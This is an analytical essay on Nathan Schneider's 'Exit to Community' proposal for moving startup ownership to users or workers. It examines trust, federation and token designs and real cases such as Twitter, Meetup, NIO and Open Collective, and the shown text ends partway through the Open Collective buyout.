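# Exit to Community: Nathan Schneider's proposal for startup ownership

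## What "exit to community" means and why Schneider proposed it

Exit to Community (E2C) is a proposal for startups that have found their market. Founders and investors would transfer all or a meaningful part of the company to the people who depend on it, such as its users or workers, instead of selling it to a larger company or listing it on the stock market. Nathan Schneider, a journalist and professor of media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, proposed the idea in 2019. According to Silicon Flatirons' profile page *Nathan Schneider*, he leads the university's Media Economies Design Lab (MEDLab), which was called the Media Enterprise Design Lab when the work began. The lab's main partner was Zebras Unite, a network of startup founders, many of them women or from underrepresented groups. The network's name is a response to "unicorn", the industry's word for a startup worth a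 billion dollars. Schneider explained in *Exit To Community*, an August 2020 essay for the magazine Noema, that zebras, unlike unicorns, are real and live in groups.

### How venture capital leads to an exit

A venture capital (VC) fund collects money from pension funds and other institutions, buys shares in young companies and has to return the money with a gain. It usually buys preferred stock, which pays out before common shares if the company is sold or wound up. While the company stays private, those shares are hard to sell, and a startup that spends everything on growth pays no dividends. The fund therefore gets its money back only through an exit, which is either a sale to another company or an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of the company's shares on a stock market.

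Most of a fund's investments disappoint. In *The emergence of democratic firms in the platform economy* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on E2C written jointly with Schneider, the legal scholar Morshed Mannan notes that the business relies on "home runs" in only 10 to 20 percent of investments. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten startups and wants to triple its money. If two succeed and eight return nothing, each success has to return $15 million; if only one succeeds, it has to return $30 million. Nobody knows in advance which companies will succeed, so the fund has reason to push all ten to aim for that kind of growth. A company that could pay its owners a steady $200,000 a year counts as a failure on this measure, however much its users like it.

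Mannan cites a study of 3,600 venture-backed companies between 1985 and 2010, in which 40 percent were acquired within ten years of their founding and 17 percent went public. Some of the rest had closed, and others were what investors call "zombies," companies that cover their costs but that nobody wants to buy at a price the fund would welcome.

Schneider objects that the prospect of an exit determines what a company is for long before the exit happens. In the founding essay, Internet of Ownership's *Startups Need a New Option*, he compared a startup to a hot potato that one group of investors buys in order to pass to the next, and called the arrangement "sort of pyramid-scheme-ish". The pyramid scheme comparison goes too far, since whoever buys a profitable company gets its profits. His narrower point, that an exit often ends whatever social aim the company had, is better supported. Mannan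 observes that acquirers often shut down the startups they buy, and that users who leave a platform lose contacts and reputation they cannot take with them. Users have no part in deciding on the sale, even though they have the most to lose from it.

He also had inequality in mind. *Exit to Community* (Schneider, 2020), a memo for a Stanford conference that February, begins with the investor Paul Graham's claim that eliminating great variations in wealth would mean eliminating startups. Schneider hoped that a different exit would break the link between startups and inequality.

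### Where the idea came from

The University of Colorado Boulder's project page *Internet of Ownership* lists a 2017 slide deck called "Exit to Co-op" by Schneider and Jason Wiener, a lawyer for social enterprises. Two years later, Schneider broadened the name to "Exit to Community" (E2C). MEDLab's *Exit to Community* dates his essay in the online magazine Hacker Noon to September 16, 2019. The essay credits Wiener, Zebras Unite, and three older bodies of thought. E2C makes the most sense as a combination of those three.

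The first is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which the American lawyer Louis Kelso invented and which US law has recognized as a retirement plan since 1974. A company sets up a trust for its employees. The trust borrows money to buy shares, often from the founder, with the shares as security and the company as guarantor. The company then makes tax-deductible payments to the trust, which uses them to repay the loan, and the shares pass into employees' individual accounts. Employees put up no cash, but the law guarantees them a vote on the shares in their accounts only for major transactions, such as a merger or a sale of the whole business. Mannan points out that contractors and people who post content without pay generally fall outside the legal definition of an employee, so an ordinary ESOP would miss most of the people a platform relies on.

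Platform cooperativism is a movement to apply the cooperative model to online businesses. The scholar Trebor Scholz named it, and Schneider helped organize it from 2014. A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be workers, customers or other businesses. Each member normally has one vote, regardless of how much they invest. Members share the surplus according to how much they take part in the business, which a worker cooperative might measure by hours worked. Outsiders can invest, but a cooperative cannot offer them the votes they may expect.

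Steward-ownership, which a network called Purpose promotes, keeps control with people active in the company and puts most of the profit back into its mission. Camille Canon of Purpose co-wrote the primer *Exit to Community* (Alleyne, Canon and colleagues, 2020), which MEDLab and Zebras Unite published on August 31, 2020. The other five writers were the human rights specialists Malene Alleyne and Amelia Evans, the investor Yichen Feng, Mara Zepeda of Zebras Unite, and Schneider. The six presented E2C as a strategy still in the making and said they did not fully know how to make it work. Mannan and Schneider (2021) then supplied detailed designs using a trust, a federation and digital tokens in a law review article also titled *Exit To Community*. In February 2022, MEDLab announced a separate, worker-managed group to carry on the work (*Introducing the Exit to Community Collective*, 2022).

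### What the three words cover

Alleyne and colleagues define an exit as the outcome a startup seeks, a looser definition than the industry uses. In his essay, Schneider asks that founders receive a reward that makes their risk worthwhile and that investors get a fair return, so an exit to community (E2C) is a sale on unusual terms and rarely a gift. Founders may stay on to run the company, but the new owners should be able to dismiss them.

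"Community" has two definitions in this literature. Alleyne and colleagues use it for the people who especially depend on a startup: those who built it, those it brings together and those it affects most. Suppliers and investors can belong. Mannan's narrower definition includes only people who both use a platform and contribute labor to it, and who form bonds by doing so over time. Labor is meant broadly and includes posting and moderating.

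The primer defines ownership as control rights (a say in decisions) and residual rights (a claim on the profit left after costs). Users need not run the company day to day, since a trusted body can exercise control for them. Mannan adds that ownership must be "broad-based", reaching all or most of a class of stakeholders, so share options for executives would not count. But under the chapter's wording, meaningful financial *or* governance rights over part or all of a company are also enough. A profit share without a vote could therefore qualify as E2C, even though its holders would have no power to prevent the next sale. Schneider's own threshold, a part of the company substantial enough "to make a difference", does not settle whether such a share qualifies.

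Exit to community differs from two similar arrangements. In the first, a startup begins as a cooperative, which the primer recommends where a clear group of members has a clear shared need and the means to pay for it. In the second, called "exit with community," workers or users receive shares and take a portion of the price when the company is sold to an ordinary buyer. The private equity firm KKR has done this with employees of manufacturers it bought and resold. This spreads the money more widely than a typical sale, but only once. Later workers get nothing, and the new owner is as free as any other to put profit first.

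| Arrangement | Owners while the company is young | Owners afterwards | Who is paid at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional exit | Founders and investors | An acquirer or stock market shareholders | Founders, investors, employees with shares |
| Exit with community | Founders and investors, with stakes for workers or users | An acquirer or stock market shareholders | The same, plus those workers or users |
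| Cooperative from the start | Members | Members | No handover |
| Exit to community | Founders and investors | The community, wholly or in part | Founders and investors |

### Why wait until the company is mature?

Schneider has supported new cooperatives for years and co-founded Start.coop, an accelerator for them, so he needs a reason for not recommending that route to everyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

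1. A young startup usually has to change its plan drastically several times, and a large body of co-owners would make those decisions slower and harder.
2. Most such ventures are risky, and it may be unfair to load that risk on early users or workers.
3. A startup that has found its market has people who depend on it, and it should answer to them.
4. Control should therefore sit with founders and early investors at first, and pass to the community later.

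Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, endorsed the primer on its release page, MEDLab's *Exit to Community* (2020). He wrote that founder dictatorship is best for early projects and heavy involvement of users or other stakeholders is best for mature ones.

The first two premises are weaker than they look. Alleyne and colleagues themselves separate governance from operations. In their account, owners set the mission and some limits, managers do the rest, and leaders of an early startup need the same freedom whether users or investors own it. If that is right, a young company could have community owners who leave the founders alone. A startup could also limit users' risk by giving them free shares, as it gives options to employees, so that they would lose no savings if it failed. I put more weight on the difficulty of raising money, which the primer treats as a drawback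 of cooperatives. Somebody has to pay for the search for a market, and the investors most willing to do so want votes and a large possible gain.

But that reason creates the main difficulty for the fourth step, because by the time the company is mature, its investors can block the transfer. Alleyne and colleagues reprint a standard term sheet (a summary of an investment deal) from the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Under it, holders of a majority of the preferred stock must approve almost any repurchase of shares, any change in the number of directors, and any sale of the company. A transfer to users would normally need at least one of these. The same template gives the lead investor only one of three board seats, so the founders can run the company, but they still need the investors' consent to hand it over. Later funding rounds typically bring investors more seats. Mannan concedes that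 the fictional company in the chapter's examples has investors with unusually weak control rights, and that many real contracts let a fund veto a new business plan or replace the management. But the chapter also cites some evidence that Californian startups get milder terms.

Founders have their own reasons to hold on to their shares. They own large blocks of them, and even by the primer's account, E2C cannot compete with the biggest conventional payouts. E2C offers founders loyal staff and customers, a good reputation and a fair reward, which will appeal to some but not others.

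Schneider proposes settling the matter earlier, by writing "guardrails" into the first rounds of financing. The primer describes two. One is a non-voting share that the company can, and sometimes must, buy back at a price capped at a multiple of what the investor paid. With a cap of three times, an investor who put in $500,000 would be owed at most $1.5 million, however valuable the company became. The other is an adapted convertible note, a loan that normally turns into shares at the next funding round. The adapted note would set terms on which the community could buy the investor out. If the startup chose a conventional round instead, it would have to repay the loan with interest.

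These terms remove the veto, at least for a company that has not yet raised money, but they have drawbacks. A capped return rules out the very large gains that conventional funds need to make up for their failed investments, so most such funds will decline, and the founder has to find another kind of investor when cash is shortest. The penalty in the note is also mild enough that a startup with a very large offer could repay the loan and accept the offer.

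For companies that already have ordinary investors, Schneider suggested starting with "zombies", whose investors no longer expect a big sale. A fund that expects no better offer has little reason to use its veto, and it may prefer a modest payment from users to an indefinite wait. The timing argument is therefore strongest for founders who choose E2C before they raise money and for investors who have given up on a big sale. It is weakest for the fast-growing companies in between. Schneider came to think that legislation should address this gap. In *Now We Know* (2024), a retrospective from the University of Colorado Boulder, he wrote that advocates had concentrated on small loans for small companies and neglected the eventual exits of the most successful ones. He cites as precedents the 1974 law on ESOPs and the 1979 change in US pension rules that let retirement money flow into venture capital.

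### Which community?

Even willing founders have to decide who the new owners will be. Alleyne and colleagues propose a two-step test. The founders first list everyone whose life or rights the company affects or might affect, including people far away and people it harms. They then identify the most vulnerable people on that list, meaning those whose livelihood or human rights depend on what the company does. In this step they look especially for groups that companies tend to overlook, such as migrant workers, disabled people and children.

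For a ride-hailing platform, the first step includes drivers, passengers and salaried staff, as well as taxi drivers who lose business and residents affected by the traffic. The second probably ranks full-time drivers first, because the platform may be most of their income, though a disabled passenger with no other transport also has a strong claim. The test is useful here because it would stop a founder from calling a transfer to the engineers an exit to community. Mannan's requirement of broad-based ownership would also rule this out.

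It does not specify how the founder should divide power. Drivers want more of each fare, passengers want lower fares, and staff want salaries and secure jobs, all out of the same revenue. Giving each person one vote would not resolve this. Uber reported 22,263 employees and 3.9 million active drivers in 2019, so drivers would outnumber staff by about 175 to one, and someone who drove twice a month would have the same vote as someone who drove every day. Some US states have a form of cooperative with separate classes of member, which could give each group its own seats on the board. Someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets, and neither vulnerability nor contribution determines the number. The two definitions of community also give different results for the displaced taxi driver, who passes the primer's first step but falls outside Mannan's definition.

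Schneider chose a vague term deliberately. In *Nathan Schneider on "Exit to Community for Crypto Networks"*, an interview with Austin Robey, co-founder of the music platform Ampled, he recalled moving from "exit to co-op" to "the maximum vagueness of 'community'" because a cooperative is only one of many ways to organize shared ownership. He was right to leave the legal form open. An ESOP suits a stable firm with employees but is useless for unpaid moderators, and a term tied to either cooperatives or ESOPs would have excluded good cases.

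Openness about who belongs to the community is harder to defend. Schneider told Robey that people had already misused the term for crypto projects whose "community" was a crowd with a shared interest in promoting an asset. He objected to this use but said he had no litmus test. Without one, the choice falls to the founders, who have an interest in picking owners who won't trouble them. The primer includes "Who do you want to be your boss?" among the questions for founders to consider.

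## Three legal ways to transfer a company to its community

In a 2021 law article, Mannan and Schneider work through the transfer for an invented company called CoSocial. The San Francisco corporation runs a social network, where users manage and moderate interest groups, and a marketplace, where users hire each other. It earns money from advertising and a small commission on each job. CoSocial has 50 million monthly users and was valued at $500 million in its last funding round. Both figures are loosely modeled on the publishing site Medium. The founders and their families hold 47 percent of the shares, the staff option pool 10 percent, and eight investors the other 43 percent. The founders appoint four of the seven directors.

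The company's growth has slowed, and its lead investor wants more aggressive targeted advertising and a larger commission. The founders think this would drive users away. They have enough board votes to refuse, but refusing wouldn't get the investors their money back. Mannan and Schneider propose three legal ways to transfer the company to its community.

| Design | Who ends up with the shares | Who chooses the board | What users receive |
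|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | A perpetual purpose trust | A committee elected by users, staff, founders and, until the trust buys them out, investors | Part of the trust's dividends, according to how much business they do on the platform |
| Federation | A cooperative of user-run groups | The groups, with one vote each | Any surplus their own group pays out |
| Tokenized shares | Individual users | Shareholders, with one vote each at first | Fee rebates, and shares if they buy them |

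### What the buyout would cost

Mannan and Schneider name no price, but their figures allow an estimate. At the last valuation, the investors' 43 percent is worth $215 million, or $4.30 per monthly user. Buying the founders' shares at the same price would add $235 million. Most people who open a free app once a month will not pay to own it. If one in fifty did, each would have to pay $215 to buy the investors' shares alone.

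Users don't pay this money up front in any of the three designs, so the company has to earn it. A ten-year loan of $215 million at 8 percent interest would cost about $32 million a year, and Mannan and Schneider say CoSocial's marketplace has only "moderate recurring revenue". A debt that size could push the new owners to adopt the advertising and commissions that the founders refused.

A lower price would ease the problem, and Mannan and Schneider expect one because CoSocial has become a zombie company with little prospect of a lucrative sale. In their story, the investors get their money back "and a bit more". If CoSocial had raised $132 million, as Medium had by 2018, repaying that amount would cost $2.64 per monthly user.

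For investors, $132 million today is the better deal if they see a one in ten chance of selling CoSocial for $2 billion within five years and otherwise expect next to nothing. Their 43 percent share would be worth $86 million on average, before accounting for the wait. Holding on also takes up time that fund managers could spend helping a more promising company. But the calculation changes if a rival would pay $400 million for CoSocial now, because the investors' share would be $172 million. A company with 50 million loyal users may well attract such an offer.

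The eight investors may also disagree with each other. The first venture fund bought in when CoSocial was valued at $9 million, and the latest investors bought in at $500 million. A discounted price per share would still give the first fund a large gain but leave the latest investors with a loss. Returning only what each investor put in would spare the latest investors that loss but wipe out the first fund's profit.

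US tax law helps a little. Investors could take a gain of up to ten times their outlay free of federal tax if they bought newly issued shares in a company with under $50 million in assets (the limit when Mannan and Schneider wrote) and held them for five years. The first fund paid $3 million, so it could exempt up to $30 million of gain. The exemption makes a modest profit more attractive, but it applies equally to a sale to a rival.

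Mannan and Schneider suggest borrowing from social lenders and from investors who share the company's aims. The company could also sell non-voting preferred shares to accredited investors (people and institutions that meet legal tests of wealth or financial knowledge). Banks regularly finance ESOPs, but MEDLab's primer warns that a technology startup has almost nothing to pledge as collateral beyond its laptops. A lender would have to rely on CoSocial's future income and would charge for the risk.

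Mannan and Schneider therefore want Congress to give sales to trusts that include users the same tax break as sales to ESOPs. An owner who sells shares to a qualifying ESOP can put off capital gains tax indefinitely by reinvesting the proceeds in certain other securities. A founder who sells shares that cost almost nothing for $50 million would owe about $10 million at a federal rate of 20 percent. With the deferral, the founder could sell for as little as $40 million, a fifth less, and have as much to invest. The tax break would do less to persuade a venture fund whose money comes largely from pension funds, which generally pay no tax on such gains. Subsidizing people who use an app is also harder to justify than subsidizing workers' retirement.

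### A trust that holds the shares

An ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can sue if the trustee mismanages it. That suits a family or a workforce but not millions of users who come and go. A perpetual purpose trust instead holds property for a stated purpose, which must be specific, lawful and possible to carry out. Several US states, including Delaware, allow such a trust to last forever. Elsewhere the founders may have to set an end date, up to 125 years away in the United Kingdom.

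For CoSocial the transfer would go as follows:

1. The board sets up "CoTrust" in Delaware, with the purpose of letting users share in the company's profits and governance.
2. It appoints a trustee to run the trust and an "enforcer" who can go to court if the trustee departs from the purpose.
3. Founders, investors, staff and active users elect a Trust Protector Committee. The committee can dismiss the trustee and the enforcer, approves payments and names company directors.
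4. The trust gradually acquires all the shares, starting with the investors' and the option pool. Staff give up their options in return for dividends and seats on the committee.
5. The committee names two of the seven directors at first. As the investors leave and the trust gains control of the company, it comes to name all seven.

Once the trust owns shares, nobody can sell them. Users don't have to buy anything when they join and have nothing to sell when they leave. The arrangement also avoids most securities law problems, because users receive cash rather than stock.

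Users receive their share of the trust's income as a monthly "divi", an old cooperative word for a member's dividend. If users paid each other $1 billion a year through CoSocial and the trust handed out $10 million, someone with $2,000 of business would get $20. But a volunteer who moderates a group of 100,000 people and never sells anything would get nothing, even though Mannan's definition of community stresses such unpaid work. For platforms whose users rarely pay each other, Mannan and Schneider suggest that the trust keep the income and spend it on organizing and advocacy by users.

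Getting the new owners to make decisions is the harder problem. Mannan and Schneider concede that companies owned by their stakeholders can cost more to govern, citing the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), which argues that collective decisions become expensive when owners want different things. CoSocial's freelancers, for example, would want a lower commission, while its casual users would want fewer advertisements. Mannan and Schneider reply that the trust gives all of them a single purpose and that the committee can replace trust officers who neglect it. These measures would help against a trustee who ignores users altogether, but a director would still have no guidance on whether to cut the commission or the advertising.

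Most users may not vote, since $20 a year gives them little reason to study the candidates. Mannan and Schneider argue that users would watch the committee closely because they have a financial interest and cannot sue as beneficiaries. The inability to sue is a weak reason to expect this, because people who cannot go to court have fewer ways to act on what they find. It also fits badly with the article's general case for ownership, which is that directors owe duties to owners and owners can sue. In this design the trust is the owner, so users depend on the enforcer.

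The voting proposals are more promising. Under "liquid" voting, users hand their vote to someone they trust and can take it back at any time. Alternatively, the company could draw a small jury of users by lot to study a disputed question and decide for everyone. The jury probably deals with apathy best, since each member of a fifty-person jury has a real chance of changing the result.

Fake accounts threaten any system that allots votes by person, and CoSocial would require government identity documents from anyone who wants to vote, as it already does for paid work. Some of the users who most need a say, such as people who post under a pseudonym for their safety, may prefer not to vote on those terms. Yet without an identity check, some of the more sophisticated voting systems would not work. In quadratic voting, which Mannan and Schneider also mention, the credits needed to cast several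 votes on one question equal the square of the number of votes, so three votes take nine credits. Someone who split nine credits among nine fake accounts could cast nine votes.

### A federation of user groups

In the second design, CoSocial gives up control of the network before its owners give up their shares. It first becomes a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may pursue a public benefit alongside profit. Mannan and Schneider want this protection because of *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-ads site Craigslist. A Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary company could not use a takeover defense to preserve a culture that did not put shareholder value first.

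Next, CoSocial publishes its software under a copyleft license, which lets anyone run and modify the code as long as they pass on the same freedoms. User groups set up their own servers, called nodes, which they usually register as local cooperatives. Each node sets its own rules on moderation, advertising and personal data, and a common protocol lets users of different nodes talk to each other, much as email does. The nodes then form a joint body, CoNet Cooperative, in which each node has one vote. CoNet runs services that work better at scale, such as payments and recommendations.

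Users pay nodes, and nodes pay CoNet monthly dues and transaction fees. At first, much of this money covers CoSocial's staff and running costs. Later, CoNet uses part of it to buy shares, and the company donates other shares it has bought back. Eventually, CoNet offers to buy the remaining shares and merges with the company. Nodes can pay any surplus to their members, or admit investors whose return they cap at, say, 6 percent.

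Two-thirds of each class of shareholders must approve the conversion. The investors hold all the preferred stock, and just over a third of that stock, or about 14 percent of the company, is enough to block it. In Mannan and Schneider's example, the founders persuade the investors that the change will pay off in the long run, which is perhaps the least plausible step in the article. CoSocial's shares are probably worth less once users can run the software themselves and take their groups elsewhere. That makes the shares cheaper for the cooperative to buy but gives investors a good reason to vote no. Investors who are outvoted can demand fair market value for their shares in cash.

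Paying the investors would also be slow. If CoNet could set aside $10 million a year, it would need more than 21 years to buy their shares at the last valuation. CoSocial might not be able to collect its share of the nodes' revenue as described, either. Mannan and Schneider give the GNU Affero General Public License as an example of a suitable license, but it forbids royalties for using the software. The company would have to charge for its payment system or other services instead.

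Benefit corporation status gives users little protection while they wait. Mannan notes that normally only shareholders can sue over a neglected public benefit, that few of them qualify, and that directors who lose do not have to pay damages.

Experience with other federated networks suggests that most activity will gather in a few large nodes. Giving each node one vote stops the large ones from taking over CoNet, while larger refunds reward them for the extra business they bring. But a node with ten million members then has the same vote as one with fifty, and a group could multiply its votes by splitting into small nodes. Under any voting rule, a large node can also threaten to leave and take its members with it. CoNet would probably need a minimum node size and some extra voting weight for large nodes, which would mean giving up the simple equality that Mannan and Schneider prefer.

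They also worry about the opposite danger, that the central body will come to expect the local members to serve it, as has sometimes happened in large cooperative federations and international law firms. A few insiders can also take control of individual nodes, as they have with self-hosted game servers and fan wikis. Registering each node as a cooperative would at least give its members formal votes and a quorum rule.

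### Shares recorded on a blockchain

In the third design, users own the shares directly. CoSocial starts accepting cryptocurrency for jobs, takes its commission in the same currency and returns part of it to users as a rebate. Its board then turns every existing share into a digital token called a "CoShare". The tokens are recorded on a blockchain, a database that many computers keep identical copies of. Users can spend their rebates on CoShares or fractions of them, and the investors sell theirs as users buy.

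Mannan and Schneider say this costs users little or nothing, but the company pays instead. If a typical freelancer does $2,000 of business a year, and CoSocial charges 5 percent and returns a fifth of the fee, the rebate is $20 a year. If 2.15 million such users put every rebate into shares for five years, they would raise the $215 million. But each dollar returned to users reduces profit by a dollar, and 43 percent of that profit belonged to the investors at the start, so the investors would be paying for a good part of their own buyout.

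Tokens are easy to sell, which helps staff who want to turn their shares into money. Unlike the trust, though, tokens would let users sell CoSocial to a rival one share at a time, unless the company programmed limits into them.

Voting rules affect how easily someone could buy control. If every share carries a vote, a rich buyer can collect a majority. Mannan and Schneider choose one vote per holder, which California law permits. But someone with 1,000 tokens could spread them over 1,000 digital wallets, so the company would again have to check identities.

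Once users hold most of the shares, they could switch to reputation scores that people earn through useful contributions, cannot sell, and lose if they stop contributing. This would make it harder to gain influence with money alone. But somebody has to judge which contributions are useful, and friends can praise each other's work. Mannan and Schneider would allow negative votes against such cliques. They also concede that no voting software captures the bargaining that happens outside it, and that the governance of Ethereum and similar networks has been less decentralized than their supporters hoped.

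US securities law is a more immediate obstacle. A company must register any sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, or find an exemption, and many exemptions exclude ordinary buyers or cap the amount. In 2018, the messaging company Telegram tried to avoid registration by selling 175 wealthy buyers rights to a planned token. In 2020, a federal court stopped it from delivering the tokens because the terms of the deal showed that Telegram expected those buyers to resell to the public. Mannan and Schneider accept that a court would probably treat the sale of CoShares to users the same way.

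They mention two routes for resales. Rule 144 lets holders who do not run or control the company resell after a year, and Rule 144A allows sales to large institutions. An investor could sell some shares under Rule 144, but a program that CoSocial organized for millions of users would look much more like a public offering. An SEC proposal from November 2020 came closer to what they need. It would let platforms pay workers partly in shares, up to 15 percent of a worker's annual pay and $75,000 over three years. CoSocial's freelancers might qualify, but people who only post or moderate would not.

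Mannan and Schneider expected the law to become friendlier to tokens, and it has, though not in the way CoSocial needs. In January 2026, SEC staff explained in a *Statement on Tokenized Securities* that a company may keep its official shareholder register on a blockchain but must still register a sale or find an exemption (SEC, 2026). The statement has no legal force, but it makes clear that the record-keeping part of the design is acceptable.

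On September 17, 2026, the SEC went further and let certain venues trade tokenized shares without registering as stock exchanges. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) describes the exemption as conditional and limited to five years. It covers tokenized versions of stocks that already trade on an exchange. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) adds that it applies only to trading between holders, not to a company's first sale of tokens. CoSocial is private, so it could use the exemption only after listing its shares, which is the kind of exit it set out to avoid.

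### Which design fits which company

Mannan and Schneider decline to rank the three and match them to different businesses:

- Tokens suit a platform whose users pay each other often and in many ways, because rebates then add up.
- A trust devoted to oversight suits one that collects personal data but seldom handles users' money. It would disappoint users who mainly want a payout.
- Federation suits a communications network so large that users have few alternatives, since nodes would bring competition inside it. In a market that is already competitive, they warn, the extra work of governing could cripple a startup.

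CoSocial is part social network and part marketplace, so none of these descriptions fits it exactly, and Mannan and Schneider expect hybrids. For example, a trust could hold the controlling shares while local groups ran their own moderation. The trust also looks like the most practical place to start. Several US states already allow it, and it does not require the company to sell securities to the public, though finding the money is the main obstacle.

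Mannan and Schneider also assume that some staff will leave. An engineer who joined for valuable options may not want a small yearly dividend instead, though options are hard to turn into cash anyway when no sale of the company is expected. Above all, they say that every version needs responsible leadership, first from a founder and later from directors who take seriously their duty to monitor managers. They end by admitting that only experiments and further comparison can show whether the designs are "truly feasible, practical, and even desirable". They want that comparison to include alternatives that don't change ownership, such as regulation and pressure from employees.

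## What happened when companies and campaigns tried it

In his 2024 retrospective for the University of Colorado Boulder, Schneider conceded that attempts at E2C had had "mixed results". The fundraising platform Open Collective is the clearest case of a startup that planned an exit to community under that name and then handed over its platform. Most of the other well-known examples either began before Schneider coined the name or never went through.

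| Case | Who proposed it | What changed hands | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2016–17 | Users and two shareholders | Nothing | Nobody | Shareholders voted no |
| Organically Grown, 2018 | The company | Control and a share of profit | Social lenders | A trust owns the company |
| NIO, 2019 | The founder | Income from 2 percent of the shares | The founder | Users help spend the income, and the founder keeps the votes |
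| Meetup, 2019 | Schneider and Zebras Unite | Nothing | Nobody | Ordinary buyers took it |
| Gitcoin, 2021 | The company | Voting tokens | No cash purchase | Users received tokens |
| Open Collective, 2024 | The company and its largest customer | The platform and its income | Mainly the chief executive | A nonprofit runs the platform |

### Demands from outside: Twitter and Meetup

Schneider helped organize the #BuyTwitter campaign, which began three years before his essay. About 3,300 people signed a petition for user ownership of Twitter. Two stockholders, James McRitchie and Steffen Sauerteig, then filed a formal proposal. Twitter tried to dismiss it, but the SEC rejected the attempt, so the company had to put the proposal to a shareholder vote.

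According to The Internet of Ownership's *Vote for Exit to Democratic User Ownership* (2016), the campaigners asked Twitter only to hire consultants, who would report by October 2017 on whether it could sell the platform to its users through a cooperative or something similar. They argued that users who bought in would bring new revenue, and that Twitter could set fairer rules on abuse once it no longer faced quarterly pressure from the stock market. They didn't name a price or say where the money would come from.

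Twitter's *Form 8-K* (2017) reports 16.0 million shares for the proposal and 323.8 million against in that May's vote, or 4.7 percent support. The campaigners needed more than 3 percent to try again the next year. McRitchie told a reporter, in a remark that Co-op News repeated, that the proposal "caught fire not with shareholders; it caught fire with users". The basic difficulty with a company already on the stock market is that its users have no votes. Schneider later wrote that if the campaign had won, "perhaps Twitter would still exist". This is a stretch, because a win would have produced a consultants' report, and the users would still have needed to raise the money to buy the company, for which Elon Musk paid about $44 billion in 2022.

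Meetup, a site where people organize local groups, was a much more realistic target. WeWork, the office-rental company that owned it, needed to sell it after abandoning an IPO in 2019. That November, Schneider and three founders from the Zebras Unite circle proposed a user buyout in The Internet of Ownership's *Meetup to the People* (2019).

Schneider recalls that Meetup's founder wanted the deal, the price was low and users already paid for the service, so a lender could have expected regular repayments. But no investor or lender would back the deal. WeWork sold Meetup to a group of investors in 2020, and the Italian app company Bending Spoons bought it in 2024.

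Meetup is stronger evidence against E2C than Twitter is, because nearly everything except the money was in place. However, Schneider doesn't say which lenders refused or on what terms, and the seller was short of cash while the group still had to devise a way to finance the purchase. A less hurried owner might have given the group time to do so.

### Organically Grown's move to a trust

Organically Grown Company, an Oregon wholesaler of organic produce, completed its transfer to perpetual trust ownership, and MEDLab's primer lists it among the models to study. But its employees and the farmers who supplied it already owned it, partly through an ESOP, according to the National Center for Employee Ownership's *ESOP Company Transitions to Perpetual Trust Ownership*, so it was not a startup looking for its first exit.

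Fifty by Fifty, an employee-ownership initiative, reports that many of Organically Grown's founder-owners were nearing retirement and that the company worried about paying them while still investing in the business. A company with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) has to buy back the shares of employees who leave at their current value, so it owes more as it succeeds. For example, if thirty people with $200,000 each in shares retired within a few years, a company would need $6 million that it could not spend on trucks or warehouses.

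In July 2018, Organically Grown Company began to buy back all its shares and move them into a perpetual purpose trust, which can hold them indefinitely. Lenders with social aims provided the money. RSF Social Finance led the loan and announced the change in *Organically Grown Company Pioneers Groundbreaking Ownership Structure* (2018). The Oregon Community Foundation lent $750,000 of the total, according to The Packer's *Organically Grown Co. moves to a new ownership model*.

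A chart on the Oregon Legislature's website shows the trust with majority ownership and voting control of Organically Grown Company. Outside investors hold preferred shares without votes, and representatives of stakeholders, including customers, growers and employees, help oversee the trust. By the time of the company's *Organically Grown Co 2021 Benefit Report*, the trust owned the company, which used a set formula to share profits among stakeholders. The head of Sundance, a grocery store that buys from Organically Grown, also turned to this kind of trust to preserve the store's culture, according to OPB's *Can a business be owned by its purpose?* (2024).

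Under the ESOP, employees had accounts that gained value with the company. The trust instead offers them a share of profits and some influence. That may be a good trade for someone who joins at 25 and wants the company to last, but a worse one for someone who expected to retire on the shares.

### NIO's trust for car owners

NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, combined a conventional exit with a gift to its customers. Its founder, William Li, described the plan in the prospectus for the company's 2018 stock market listing and set up the NIO Users Trust the following year. NIO's *Blue Sky Coming* confirms that the trust's 50 million shares all came from Li's personal holding. E2C.how's *NIO* (2023), a case study by the Exit to Community Collective, reports that they made up a third of it.

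NIO car owners sit on the trust's board and help decide how to invest and spend the income from the shares. Individual owners have no claim to a payout, and the trust gives them no vote on how NIO makes or prices its cars.

NIO calls the trust "independent" on its website, but in its annual report for 2025 it describes the trust as "under the control of Mr. Bin Li", which is Li's Chinese name. The trust has only 2.0 percent of NIO's shares but 7.9 percent of the votes, because about two-thirds of its shares carry eight votes each. Li controls 34.0 percent of the votes, including the trust's, so nearly a quarter of his voting power comes from the shares he set aside for users.

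The trust once had the right to nominate a director, but that right lapsed after NIO listed in Hong Kong and will return only if NIO leaves that exchange. The Collective rates the case "ambiguous", which seems generous. Mannan's definition accepts financial rights without votes, but NIO's customers share a fund financed by shares that someone else owns. They would have no way to object if Li sold control of the company.

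### Open Collective's forced exit

Open Collective lets informal groups, such as open-source software projects and neighborhood charities, raise and spend money in public view. Most of these groups have no legal status of their own. A nonprofit called a fiscal host holds the money for them and passes part of its fees to the platform.

Open Collective raised about $2.8 million from investors and made its first profit in 2020. A year later, it published its first thoughts on an exit to community (Open Collective, 2021). Ben Nickolls and Shannon Wray later described what followed in a conference talk (Nickolls and Wray, 2026, *The buyout*). Nickolls runs Open Source Collective, the platform's largest host, and was also on the company's leadership team. Wray is the platform's head of operations.

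The plan did not move beyond discussion until 2024, when another large host, the Open Collective Foundation, closed and the platform lost about half its income. Open Source Collective now depended on a company that urgently needed new revenue, perhaps from a quite different business. But because the company also depended on Open Source Collective, the host had a strong position in the negotiations. On October 1, 2024, the team moved to a new nonprofit, the Open Finance Consortium. Gardner (2024) announced the move to Open Source Collective's hosted projects in *Open Source Collective welcomes OFiCo*.

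Open Collective stated plainly that the community could not afford to buy the platform. The deal therefore worked as a swap:

1. The chief executive, Pia Mancini, donated all her shares and options to the nonprofit.
2. The company bought them back from the nonprofit and paid with the platform and some start-up money.
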